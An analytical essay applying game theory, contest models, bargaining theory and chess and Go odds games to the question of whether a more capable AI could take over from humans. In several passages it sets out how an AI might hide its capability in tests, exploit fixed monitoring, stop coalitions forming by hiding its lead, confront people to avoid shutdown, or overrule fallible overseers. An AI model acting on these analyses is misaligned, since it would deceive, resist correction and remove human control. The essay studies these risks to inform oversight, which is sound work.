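Extortion earned more than generosity only when people knew they were playing a machine and played 500 rounds. Under those conditions, extortion averaged 2.94 a round and generosity 2.26. Steady cooperation would have earned slightly more, at 3, but extortion's average rose to 3.13 over the last 60 rounds. The extorted players cooperated in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. When students didn't know they were playing a machine, generosity earned more. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than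 from a person. If so, an AI system might meet less resistance by being open about what it is. But the players were individuals with only their winnings to protect, and they couldn't respond outside the game.

People can extort too if others can see what they are committed to. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) studied a related game in which one player can profit by cooperating only some of the time. When opponents could see how often that player had cooperated in all previous rounds, 10 out of 29 players earned more than they would have from full cooperation. When opponents saw only the latest move, none of 27 did. An extortioner has to cooperate often enough to make giving in worthwhile, and opponents can't check that from a single move.

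Extortion does worse in a population whose members copy whatever succeeds. When two extortioners meet, each tries to hold its own gain at three times the other's, which is possible only if both gain nothing. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) shows that such populations evolve towards less coercive strategies. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) found in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* that the outcome depends on the size of the population. In large populations, extortioners appear for a while and help to break up groups of constant defectors, after which cooperation spreads. In very small populations, extortioners can persist.

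Longer memory can still help a strategy spread through a population, though not necessarily by exploiting other players. In a simulation in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin, 2026), strategies that remembered two rounds took over 61% of a population of 100, and players cooperated about 81% of the time. Remembering two rounds lets a player forgive a single slip and still punish repeated betrayal.

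However, humans and AI systems may form two separate populations rather than one mixed population. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion has much better prospects between separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it. AI systems that dealt only with people would avoid the main penalty for extortion, which comes from meeting other extortioners, but systems that also had to bargain with one another would not.

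### Thinking one step further than the opponent

Level-*k* models limit how far players think about each other's thinking. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically and may pick at random. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. Suppose a large group of people each name a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players average 50, so level-1 players name 33, level-2 players name 22 and level-3 players name 15. If everyone were perfectly rational and knew it, they would all name 0. But in a room full of level-1 players, someone who names 22 wins and someone who names 0 loses, because the best strategy is to think one step further than the other players actually do.

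Deeper thinking may also be unnecessary. In 1993, the economist Dale Stahl studied an evolutionary model in which players who reasoned to different depths competed and the successful types became more common. He found that players who simply choose the right action do as well as those smart enough to work it out, and do better if thinking uses up resources. Similarly, a bank that requires two signatures for every large transfer doesn't have to outthink each new fraudster.

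Habits are less useful in games nobody has played before. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) describes a model by Robalino and Robson with two kinds of player. One kind learns what others want, and the other learns only which actions have worked well. In a new game, the first kind can predict an opponent's behavior from its known preferences, while the second has to start learning again.

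Suppose games are built from ten possible outcomes. An observer can learn an opponent's whole ranking of them from at most 45 pairwise comparisons. Someone who learned each game separately would keep meeting new ones for a very long time, because there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways to place four different outcomes in the cells of a two-by-two game.

Heller and Mohlin's own model adds deception. Players with a higher cognitive level can sometimes mislead those below them about what they want and intend to do, but each level reduces a player's payoff by some amount. In rock-paper-scissors, clever and simple players can coexist because this reduction offsets the clever players' extra wins. Where cooperation is possible, it can last only if the gain from a betrayal is smaller than the "effective cost of deception", which is the payoff a player gives up for a higher level divided by that level's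 chance of deceiving the simplest player.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player gains an extra 2 by betraying a cooperator. If a higher level of reasoning costs 1 and its deceptions work a quarter of the time, the effective cost is 4, which exceeds that gain, so cooperation can survive. If the cost falls to 0.25, the effective cost is only 1 and cooperation breaks down. In this model, a lower cost of reasoning could be dangerous even if it made nobody better at deceiving, because more players would find deception worth trying.

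### Which conditions would apply to a takeover

Only one side can have final control, so a struggle over it looks zero-sum. Seeman proves that in a zero-sum game a player can't lose from becoming more capable. But fighting usually harms both sides, so this guarantee may not hold. In one of Seeman's examples, two players divide a fixed total, but some moves reduce the payoff of the player who makes them. Removing those deductions for only one player lowers that player's average payoff from 2.5 to 2. The more damage open conflict would do to both sides, the more the struggle resembles Chicken, where a stubborn player can beat a cleverer one.

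Much of the preparation for a takeover would be a repeated game, since an AI system would have to get past the same kinds of monitoring many times. Fixed monitoring routines are most dangerous at this stage, and random checks are most useful. The open bid for power might come only once. In a single zero-sum round, the right random mixture of moves still guarantees a player at least the value of the game, on average, against any opponent. Guess-and-check and extortion would not have time to work unless one side had learned the other's habits during the preparation.

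Against familiar threats, players with good rules have the advantage, whether or not they understand why the rules work. A first attempt at AI takeover would be new to everyone, so players who can predict what the other side wants would do better. AI models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, but people have known AI systems for only a few years and may wrongly expect them to want what humans want. Governments could reduce this disadvantage by rehearsing their responses, so that less of the situation would be new.

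The ability to make commitments could favour either side. If a law required a shutdown after any attempt at blackmail and no official could waive it, a clever AI system would have little reason to attempt blackmail. But the system would have to know about the law and believe that nobody would repeal it under pressure. AI systems could make their own commitments more believable by letting others inspect their code, though others could place little reliance on a commitment if a developer could retrain the system the next day.

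All these games also leave out growth. Ann is no stronger after winning 1,000 rounds than at the start, whereas a real winner could spend the gains on more computers or allies. Models of conflict that include resources can lead to quite different conclusions about small advantages.

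## When a small edge decides a contest and when it does not

Economists measure what an advantage is worth with a contest success function, a formula that turns two sides' efforts into chances of winning. In the most common version, which comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, a side with effective effort *x* beats a rival with effective effort *y* with probability

*p* = *x*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ)

Effective effort depends on both resources and skill. An army could get a 10% edge by having 10% more soldiers or by using the same number 10% more effectively. The exponent *r* sets how decisive the contest is. With a 10% edge, a side wins about 52% of the time if *r* is 1, 72% if *r* is 10 and 99% if *r* is 50. Whether a relative edge is enough for a takeover therefore depends on the kind of contest as well as the size of the edge.

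### What makes a contest decisive

Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe one way to derive the formula. Each side's strength is multiplied by a random number that stands for luck, and the side with the higher result wins. The less luck varies, the higher *r* is. When *r* is close to 0, the two sides have nearly equal chances of winning, whatever their strengths. As *r* grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches certainty.

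The formula considers only the ratio of the two efforts. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought that this suited battlefields with nowhere to hide, where both sides are fully informed and weapons never lose their effect. Where losers can find refuge, information is poor or the winner gets tired, he preferred a formula based on the difference between the efforts:

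*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*y* − *x*)))

If *k* is 0.04, a side with 11 units against 10 wins 51% of the time, one with 110 against 100 wins 60%, and one with 1,100 against 1,000 wins 98%. Tullock's formula gives the same odds in all three cases. In Hirshleifer's version, a side that makes no effort still keeps something, because finding and seizing everything takes the winner a lot of effort. An AI system trying to take over would face this problem too, since people who kept a few refuges and some working equipment might later reverse its victory.

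A small edge could matter more in some parts of a takeover attempt than in others. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recommends Tullock's formula with *r* equal to 1 for competition between companies and for spending on cybersecurity, where a little more effort brings a little more success. A 10% edge barely raises the chance of winning such contests. But setting *r* to 1 is a modeling choice, and a small edge would matter far more if a single flaw opened every computer on a network.

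Attacking may also be an advantage or a disadvantage. Jia and Skaperdas add a weight for each side to the formula, usually in the defender's favour. If the weights favour the defender two to one and *r* is 1, an attacker who puts in 10% more effort than the defender wins only 35% of the time. If they favour the attacker two to one instead, an attacker who puts in 10% less effort still wins about 64% of the time. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) argues that a strong advantage for attackers makes wars more likely, but also quicker and less costly.

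Good strategy mattered a great deal in a set of battles fought between 1600 and 1989, according to an analysis by Rotte and Schmidt that Jia and Skaperdas report. Better leadership raised the attacker's estimated chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, and better intelligence raised it by about 26. Raising the ratio of attackers to defenders by one, say from 2:1 to 3:1, added only about 5 points. Historians rated the leaders after the battles and may have given the winners too much credit, though Jia and Skaperdas cite evidence that this bias was not severe. The gap between a good general and a bad one may also be much larger than 10%.

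### How repetition magnifies an edge

A player with a 55% chance in each round has an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds, and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. The player's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. After 101 rounds, the expected lead is about 10 wins, and luck typically moves it by about 10 either way. After 1,001 rounds, the expected lead is about 100, and luck typically moves it by about 31.

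Repetition can also explain why one contest is more decisive than another. Häfner (2012), in *Clausewitz on Auctions*, models a war as a tug-of-war between two teams that fight a series of battles, and uses this to justify Tullock's formula. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) also studies tug-of-war contests, in which a side wins by getting far enough ahead. In the simplest case, a side wins each battle with probability *w* and needs a lead of *n* battles to win the war. Its chance of winning the war is

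*w*ⁿ / (*w*ⁿ + (1 − *w*)ⁿ)

This is Tullock's formula with *r* equal to *n*. Suppose a 10% edge gives a side a 52.4% chance of winning each battle. If the war requires a lead of 10 battles, the side wins it 72% of the time, after an average of about 93 battles. If it requires a lead of 50, the side wins 99% of the time, but the war lasts about 1,030 battles on average. A small edge can therefore be decisive even when every battle is mostly luck, if the war goes on long enough.

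### Small bets and single gambles

An AI system would probably start with far fewer resources than humanity. The mathematics of gambling shows when an edge can make up for this. Suppose the AI has 10 of 100 units and humanity has the other 90. They bet at even stakes until one side has everything. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* compares two ways to bet. In timid play, the gambler always bets the minimum, here one unit. In bold play, the gambler bets everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

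With a 55% chance per bet, timid play wins all 100 units with probability

(1 − (0.45/0.55)¹⁰) / (1 − (0.45/0.55)¹⁰⁰) ≈ 87%

The AI side wins only about 14% of the time with bold play. It has to win bets of 10, 20 and 40 units in a row to reach 80, which happens 17% of the time, and it can still lose from there.

| AI side's chance per bet | Timid play wins everything | Bold play wins everything |
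|---|---|---|
| 55% | 87% | 14% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 45% | about 1 in 80 million | 7% |

A player with an edge should make many small bets (timid play), and a player without one should make a few large bets (bold play). Random, an online probability textbook, proves that no strategy beats timid play when the chance of winning each bet is at least one half and bets come in whole units. Secchi (2016), in *Two-person red-and-black stochastic games*, found a similar division between timid and bold play for games with two gamblers.

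An AI side slightly better than its opponents would therefore do best in a gradual contest where each loss does little damage, such as competition for customers, money and influence. A weaker AI side would have a better chance with one surprise attack. People who have the edge should likewise avoid staking control on a single decision, for example by handing an AI system one critical task at a time and keeping the ability to take each one back.

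An AI system that openly rebels usually risks a lot. If people would shut it down for good after one failed attempt, it risks everything each time it tries. With a 55% chance of success on each attempt, it would succeed ten times in a row only 0.25% of the time. Its odds would be much better if its developer treated each failure as a bug, fixed it and put the system back to work. How people respond to failed attempts may matter more than whether the system is 5% or 15% better than they are.

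### Shared flaws, learning and coalitions

The calculation that a small edge adds up over many rounds assumes that the rounds are independent. Copies of one AI model may have the same blind spots, so they could fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people find such a flaw and then win nearly every round, as researchers did against superhuman Go programs. If they don't find it, the AI side wins 61% of rounds, so its overall chance in any single round is still 55%. Its chance of winning most of 1,001 rounds is then 90%, instead of 99.9% if the rounds were independent, and more rounds can't raise it. Humans can share weaknesses too, for example if most governments rely on the same software.

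The edge may also change. In the betting example, bold play takes about two bets on average, while timid play takes about 770, which gives people plenty of time to study the AI's methods. Suppose that after 100 bets they have learned enough to make the odds even. The AI side gains 0.1 units per bet on average, so by then it would expect to have at most 20 units. In a fair game, the chance of winning everything equals the share of the units already held, so its overall chance would be at most 20%, not 87%. The AI side could also learn, and a developer that retrained its models every few months might increase their edge faster than governments reduced it.

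In a contest with several sides, Tullock's formula gives each side's chance of winning as its *x*ʳ divided by the total for all sides. If a leader has an effective effort of 1.1 and two rivals have 1 each, the leader's chance is 1.1ʳ / (1.1ʳ + 2).

| *r* | Leader's chance if the rivals fight separately | Leader's chance if they pool their efforts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 10 | 56% | 0.3% |
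| 50 | 98% | almost 0 |

In a decisive contest, the side with a small lead has an advantage over rivals who act separately but is at a severe disadvantage if they unite. Two rivals who pooled their efforts would be more likely to win than the leader as long as they wasted less than 45% of their combined strength.

*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) points out that coalition members also fight among themselves over how to divide what they win. If managing those disputes takes substantial resources, a coalition of everyone is generally not the most efficient arrangement. An AI system could make it harder for a coalition to form against it by hiding its lead until it was too late to unite, or by offering some governments a good deal. But the coalition could also include other AI systems whose goals would suffer if the first system took control.

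In the model of anarchy in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995), several independent powers can coexist without a coalition only if fighting is not very decisive and everyone has enough income to survive. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) replaced each unified power with a group whose members could leave the fighting to others, and the balance then survived even when fighting was highly decisive. So the poor coordination that weakens institutions in a crisis may also stop any of them from pressing an advantage, and the same could apply to a loosely organised population of AI agents.

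### When fighting pays for a patient AI

Contest formulas give the odds of a fight without explaining why anyone would start one. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI system that can cooperate with people or confront them. While it cooperates, it gets a reward of 1 at each step, but people shut it down with probability *h* per step. If it confronts them, it pays a one-off cost *C*, gets no reward for that step, and is then safe forever. The system counts each future step as worth *d* times the one before, so a *d* close to 1 means great patience. It prefers confrontation if

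*C* < *d*/(1 − *d*) − 1/(1 − *d*(1 − *h*))

| Patience (*d*) | Chance of shutdown per step (*h*) | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 steps' reward |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 steps' reward |
| 0.5 | 50% | none |

In the second part of the model, a human authority chooses whether to trust the system or shut it down preemptively. Both players are rational and know each other's incentives. Trust and cooperation can last if the system would lose by confronting people. Saklakov concludes that peace is unstable if the system would lose nothing, because the authority expects an attack and shuts it down first.

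The result depends mostly on the AI's patience. Its skill at strategy plays no part, because Saklakov assumes that a takeover attempt always succeeds. The result changes considerably if an attempt can fail and leave the AI with nothing. In the first row of the table, winning is worth 99 and cooperating is worth about 50, so the AI needs a chance of success above 51% even if the fighting itself causes it no losses. An AI with a small edge and few resources would usually do better to cooperate, or to wait until its odds improved.

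The system has a motive to fight because people might shut it down. If they could guarantee that they never would, cooperation would be worth 100 to the system and confrontation at most 99, so it would have no reason to fight. But people would have given up an important means of control without a contest.

The model also assumes that humans act as one and know how patient the system is, what it would lose by fighting and how likely it is to win. Real authorities are divided and would not know these things. They might trust a system for too long if they underestimated its incentive to fight, and would shut down systems that were no threat if they overestimated it.

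### Why not strike a bargain?

War destroys things both sides want, so they could usually do better by agreeing on the likely outcome without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that such agreements exist under very broad conditions. Suppose an AI side and a human side dispute resources worth 100, the AI side has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The expected value of war is then 50 for the AI side and 30 for the human side. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gives the AI side between 50 and 70.

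Fearon argued that rational states fight for essentially two reasons. They may have private information about their strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to an agreement.

The second problem is serious when one side is growing stronger. Suppose the AI side would win a war 40% of the time this year and 80% next year, and only the final division matters. People can expect 50 from fighting now but at most 30 if they wait, because the AI side will then accept no less than 70. A permanent agreement that gave the AI side 40 and people 60 would be better for both than war this year, which is worth only 30 to the AI side. But people can't rely on the AI side to keep to 40 once it can get 70, so they have a reason to fight while they are still strong.

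Mohseni (2026) reports in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that the philosopher Simon Goldstein expects both problems to be unusually likely between humans and AI. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have proposed letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that each side would gain from continuing to trade. They exclude the most capable AI systems, which might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them.

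Mohseni's own model includes both problems. If people would halt any highly capable AI, such an AI gains by hiding its ability, whether or not it is friendly, provided that hiding has little downside and highly capable systems are not too common. People could then learn little about its strength from poor test results. If people expect a later bargain to be worse for them than the present one, they halt development even when a credible promise from the AI would have left both sides better off. People can enforce a promise more easily while they still have power over the AI than after it has learned to evade enforcement.

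Garfinkel and Skaperdas observe that a war can change the balance of power for years, while a series of short agreements leaves the rivalry in place. A side that cares a lot about the future may therefore choose to fight even when it has full information and would gain from peace in the short term. The long-term agents that the first position describes are better able to carry out a takeover and also less willing to accept an agreement instead.

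### A peaceful bargain that leaves people worse off

People could lose without a war or a takeover. In Mohseni's model, the human and AI populations bargain over a fixed stock of resources, and each can reject an offer and accept whatever follows. Mohseni asks whether people end up better off than before AI existed. Let *n* be the share of resources they need for that, *θ* the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without them, and *c* the fraction of its maximum output that they could destroy if talks failed. If the AI doesn't care about people, a bargain that it prefers to no agreement can leave them better off only if

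*n* < (1 − *θ*) + *c*

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive for people, so that they need only a tenth as much to live as well as before. If the AI could maintain 95% of its output without people, people would have to be able to destroy more than 5% of its maximum output.

The condition does not include the AI's capability. A system that became a thousand times more productive would not get a better bargain from that alone, as long as it still depended on people to the same degree and they could still do damage in proportion to its output. Mohseni assumes that neither will remain true. More capable systems would need less human labour, and the same damage would be a smaller share of their output.

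Even when the condition holds, people may get a bad deal. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them little more than they would get without an agreement, or just enough to keep them working. People also do badly if several identical groups of them can supply what the AI needs, because the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

These results require less rationality than Saklakov's. Each population must act as if it had stable preferences, but the condition above doesn't depend on how cleverly the two sides bargain. One part of the model has no planner. AI variants that keep more resources spread faster, so a variant that leaves 10% to people loses ground to one that leaves them nothing. People can prevent this only if the expected penalty (the chance of detection multiplied by the share of resources confiscated) is at least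 10%. Competition between AI systems could therefore reduce what people receive even if no system had a long-term plan to do so.

The model measures human welfare, not control. People might become poorer and still be able to switch the machines off, or become rich under machines they could no longer correct. Mohseni also accepts that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them.

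### When humans can read the AI's strategy

Developers can copy an AI system and test it as often as they like, which no opponent can do with a government. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) examines how much this would help a rational person. One human and one AI play games in which both can see every move, and they swap roles for fairness. The human can read and copy the AI's strategy at any time and always plays the best response to it. The AI can't copy or predict the human's mind.

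Ismail calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms the human in at least one game, never does worse in any other, and always plays at least as well as an average person. He proves that no such AI can exist under these assumptions. The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Continuing increases the total payoff but lets the other player stop and take the larger share.

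In the centipede game, perfectly rational players would stop at the first move, because each would expect the other to stop next. In experiments with long versions of the game, most people continue for a while and earn more. An AI that nearly always stopped at once would therefore do worse than average. An AI that often continued would lose to a human who had read its strategy and knew when to stop.

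This result depends mainly on human rationality. Ismail notes that it fails if the human has to guess the AI's strategy, chooses a poor reply, or becomes predictable to the AI. The first two failures are likely in practice, since people who can read all a model's billions of numbers still can't work out everything it will do. The definition of "superhuman" is also very strict, so an AI could fail to meet it by losing at the centipede game and still win a war. In a zero-sum game, an AI that used the right random mixture of moves would keep its security level even if its opponent knew the odds of every move.

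Even people who are far from rational benefit from access to an AI system. They can run a copy of it through thousands of situations and record what it does, without understanding why. This advantage would shrink if the system recognised tests and behaved differently in them, or if it learned enough about its overseers to predict what they would check.

### When an AI should defer to fallible humans

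In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a robot wants exactly what its human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The human knows whether the action would be good. If the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by letting the human decide.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the human to make mistakes of any kind. Suppose the robot believes that its action is good with probability *g*, in which case it gains *G*, and otherwise bad, with a loss of *L*. The human wrongly blocks a good action with probability *m* and correctly blocks a bad one with probability *b*. The robot prefers acting alone to asking if

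*g* · *m* · *G* > (1 − *g*) · *b* · *L*

The left side is what the robot expects to lose when the human stops good actions, and the right side is what it expects to save when the human stops bad ones. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that its action is good, the possible gain and loss are equal, and the human is equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions. The robot then asks only if the human's error rate is below 20%. If the loss is twice the gain, that threshold rises to a third. If the gain and loss are equal but the robot is 99% sure, the threshold falls to 1%.

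The robot has no hidden aims and doesn't want power for itself. It ignores people because it considers their judgement less reliable than its own. Because that standard is relative, inconsistent institutions could lose control even to well-meaning systems. If a government approved a plan on Monday and cancelled it on Tuesday for no clear reason, such a system would have some grounds for ignoring both decisions.

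Wängberg and colleagues assume that the robot calculates perfectly from its beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time but believes it is right 95% of the time. With equal gains and losses, it would overrule anyone it expected to be wrong more than 5% of the time, including people who are wrong 10% of the time, half as often as the system is.

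## How far better play can make up for fewer resources in real games

Chess players have long made games between unequal players interesting by having the stronger player give odds, which means starting without a piece such as a rook or the queen. The stronger player then has less material than the opponent, much as a capable AI system might face people who control most of the world's resources. Odds games usually allow a cleaner comparison of skill and resources than wars do, and one family of chess programs alone had played more than a million of them by December 2025.

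Elo ratings measure a chess player's strength. If Ann's rating is *R*ₐ and Carl's is *R*ᵦ, Ann's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. This is Tullock's formula with *r* equal to 1, if a player's effective effort is 10^(*R*/400), where *R* is the player's rating. Every 400 rating points therefore multiply effective effort by ten. Masters are rated about 2,200, grandmasters usually at least 2,500, and the best engines (chess programs) about 3,500. Players count material as one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for the queen, so each side normally starts with 39 points of material.

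### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal described a series of odds games against the engine Stockfish 14. Stockfish was rated about 3,549 and titotal about 1,100, so titotal's expected score in an even game would be about one in 1.3 million.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Material at the start | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
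| Queen | 39 to 30 | Lost only 1 of 10 games |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | Won about half |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | First draw after about 20 games, first win about 30 games later |
| Knight | 39 to 36 | Lost every game |

titotal's plan was to avoid serious blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. With an extra queen, exchanging all the knights and bishops turns a lead of 39 to 30 into one of 27 to 18, or from 30% to 50%. It also leaves the engine with fewer pieces for setting traps. An extra rook helped much less because it stands in a corner until late in the game. By the time titotal could use it, Stockfish had usually won back most of the missing material. Governments could have the same problem with troops or computers that they can't bring into use quickly.

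titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting a highly capable AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and concluded that people couldn't expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur can beat a grandmaster, given an extra queen, and that at some level of imbalance no amount of intelligence is enough. The general point holds, but the experiment badly underestimated how large the imbalance has to be, because Stockfish is poor at playing with a handicap.

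### Engines that expect human mistakes

Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself. Its volunteer developers have adapted it for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they trained it further on games in which it started without a knight against an engine that imitates strong human players. The new version played 18 games without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14, drawing 2 and losing 2. An older engine, Komodo Dragon, had won only 3 of 21 such games against grandmasters and lost 10.

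Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, did no better than Lenderman. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook. Both were blitz matches, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. Nakamura drew a match of faster games when Leela played without its queen.

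Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a stricter test held in November 2025. Nineteen strong players competed for prize money at a chess club, where organisers could rule out cheating. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. In the 31 games it started without a rook, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

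A performance rating is the rating that would make the Elo formula predict the actual result. Leela scored 22 out of 31 (71%) against opponents with an average rating of 2,166. That score corresponds to a 155-point lead, so its performance rating was 2,321. The table compares this result with the blitz games Leela played without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

| Games without a rook | Opponents' average rating | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's performance rating |
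|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes each, November 2025 | 2,166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2,321 |
| Mostly 3-minute blitz, from February 2025 | 2,714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2,909 |

Leela usually won the slow games by keeping the position so complicated that people eventually overlooked something. Barak and Edelman argued that chaos limits what a better planner can gain, but here complications helped the better player because people lost track of them first. An extra rook should be enough to win, but only for someone who makes almost no mistakes over a whole game. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, scores accuracy by comparing a player's moves with an engine's. The humans played well, but some who scored 90–92% lost, and nobody who scored below 97% won.

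### Why assuming a perfect opponent can lose

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference between the two kinds of engine. The equilibrium strategy is to choose at random with equal chances, which guarantees breaking even on average, like Ann's coin tosses in matching pennies. It still only breaks even against someone who always throws rock, while a player who throws paper wins every time. Exploitative play like this targets the mistakes a particular opponent is likely to make, but it is risky because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors.

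Most chess engines assume that the opponent will find the best replies, which is sensible in a balanced position. But an engine playing without its queen loses to perfect replies whatever it does, so this assumption gives it little reason to prefer moves that people find hard to answer. Suppose one move prolongs the game but leads only 5% of people to make a mistake, while another sets a trap that catches 30% of people and loses quickly to the rest. An engine that assumes perfect replies will avoid the trap, while one built to predict human replies will set it.

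Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how much this matters. An engine playing without a queen used either ordinary search or a new method against a fixed opponent. The first column shows how many positions the engine examined before each move.

| Positions examined | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

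With ordinary search, examining 25 times as many positions lowered the engine's win rate from 35% to 25%, because deeper search improved the opponent's predicted replies as well as the engine's own moves. Joshi's method stops refining the opponent's replies after a set number of visits to a position but keeps refining the engine's moves, so the predicted replies still include mistakes. This raised the Leela odds engines' rating against people online by about 150 Elo points.

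Familiarity with unusual positions also matters. According to Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, earlier networks that started without bishops seemed to play as if the bishops were still on the board. Some of Stockfish's trouble may have had a similar cause. Part of the odds engines' style makes sense against any opponent. Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the engines, points out that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges, since being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4.

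The odds games show that closeness to perfect play is a poor guide to who wins. Many of Leela's moves would fail against an equally strong engine, yet Leela used them to beat grandmasters from positions that flawless opponents would never lose. This supports the view that playing better than the opponent can be enough. The games don't show that ideal agency would be a weakness, because an ideal agent would weigh every reply by how likely its actual opponent was to choose it, and so would set traps for people too.

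But that edge depends on an accurate picture of the opponent. In Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating was higher against the titled players (2,417) than against the whole field, because it was set to treat every opponent as strong enough to score 50% despite the handicap. When a game began badly, it would accept an early draw from a weaker player it might have beaten. It also learned about human mistakes from a vast number of human games. An AI attempting a takeover would have no comparable record of how governments respond.

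### More material and more time

A large enough material advantage still beats better play. Leela's developers estimate that in slow games, a player rated about 2,600 has an even chance when Leela starts without a knight, and a player rated about 2,400 has an even chance when it starts without a rook. For weaker players, they offer larger handicaps, up to a queen and both rooks. Comparing Leela with Stockfish also shows how strong the effect of exploitative play is. In blitz, a player needs to be close to the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even against Leela without its queen, whereas titotal, rated about 1,100, found it easy to beat Stockfish with the same handicap.

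Extra time helps people about as much as extra material. Leela's performance rating without a rook was almost 600 points lower in the slower games in Jerusalem than in blitz, although part of the difference may be because the Jerusalem players were young and probably underrated. Slow chess is usually worth about 500 points to a human player, so the handicap seems to make time slightly more valuable.

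Even one extra second per move can affect how well better play makes up for missing pieces. In March 2026, Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game match in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. At first, each player had three minutes per game with no added time, or an equivalent limit, and Leela scored over 86% in 300 games. The organisers then added one second per move, and Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster who has been rated above 2,700, eventually beat Leela 20–14. Nobody else drew level. Leela's performance fell by more than 100 Elo points after the change, though some of its opponents had also learned from the faster games.

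In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) objected that people playing at blitz speeds blunder by overlooking the obvious, and he asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman agreed that the engine's rating would be several hundred points lower in such games. A takeover could resemble either these slower games or blitz, depending on whether people had months to think or only an afternoon.

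### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Exploitative play can also help people beat machines. In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and try to surround territory and each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest program available to the public, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program purely to beat it. The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, with access to that copy's response in any position. Its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won over 97% of games against a superhuman version. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million steps per move, which would take a fast home computer over an hour per move.

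The attacker is bad at Go, and a novice on the research team beat it easily, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games and then used it without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, Pelrine beat the strongest program then available on a Go server in 14 of 15 games. Pelrine also beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap, a head start that would let a top professional beat any opponent almost every time. Pelrine was the weaker player overall and started that game with fewer resources, but won by exploiting one weakness in the program.

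KataGo's mistake is systematic, in Hägele and colleagues' sense. If it misjudged such rings occasionally and at random, nobody could reliably exploit the error. A more consistent AI system isn't always harder to beat, because its opponents can count on it to repeat its mistakes.

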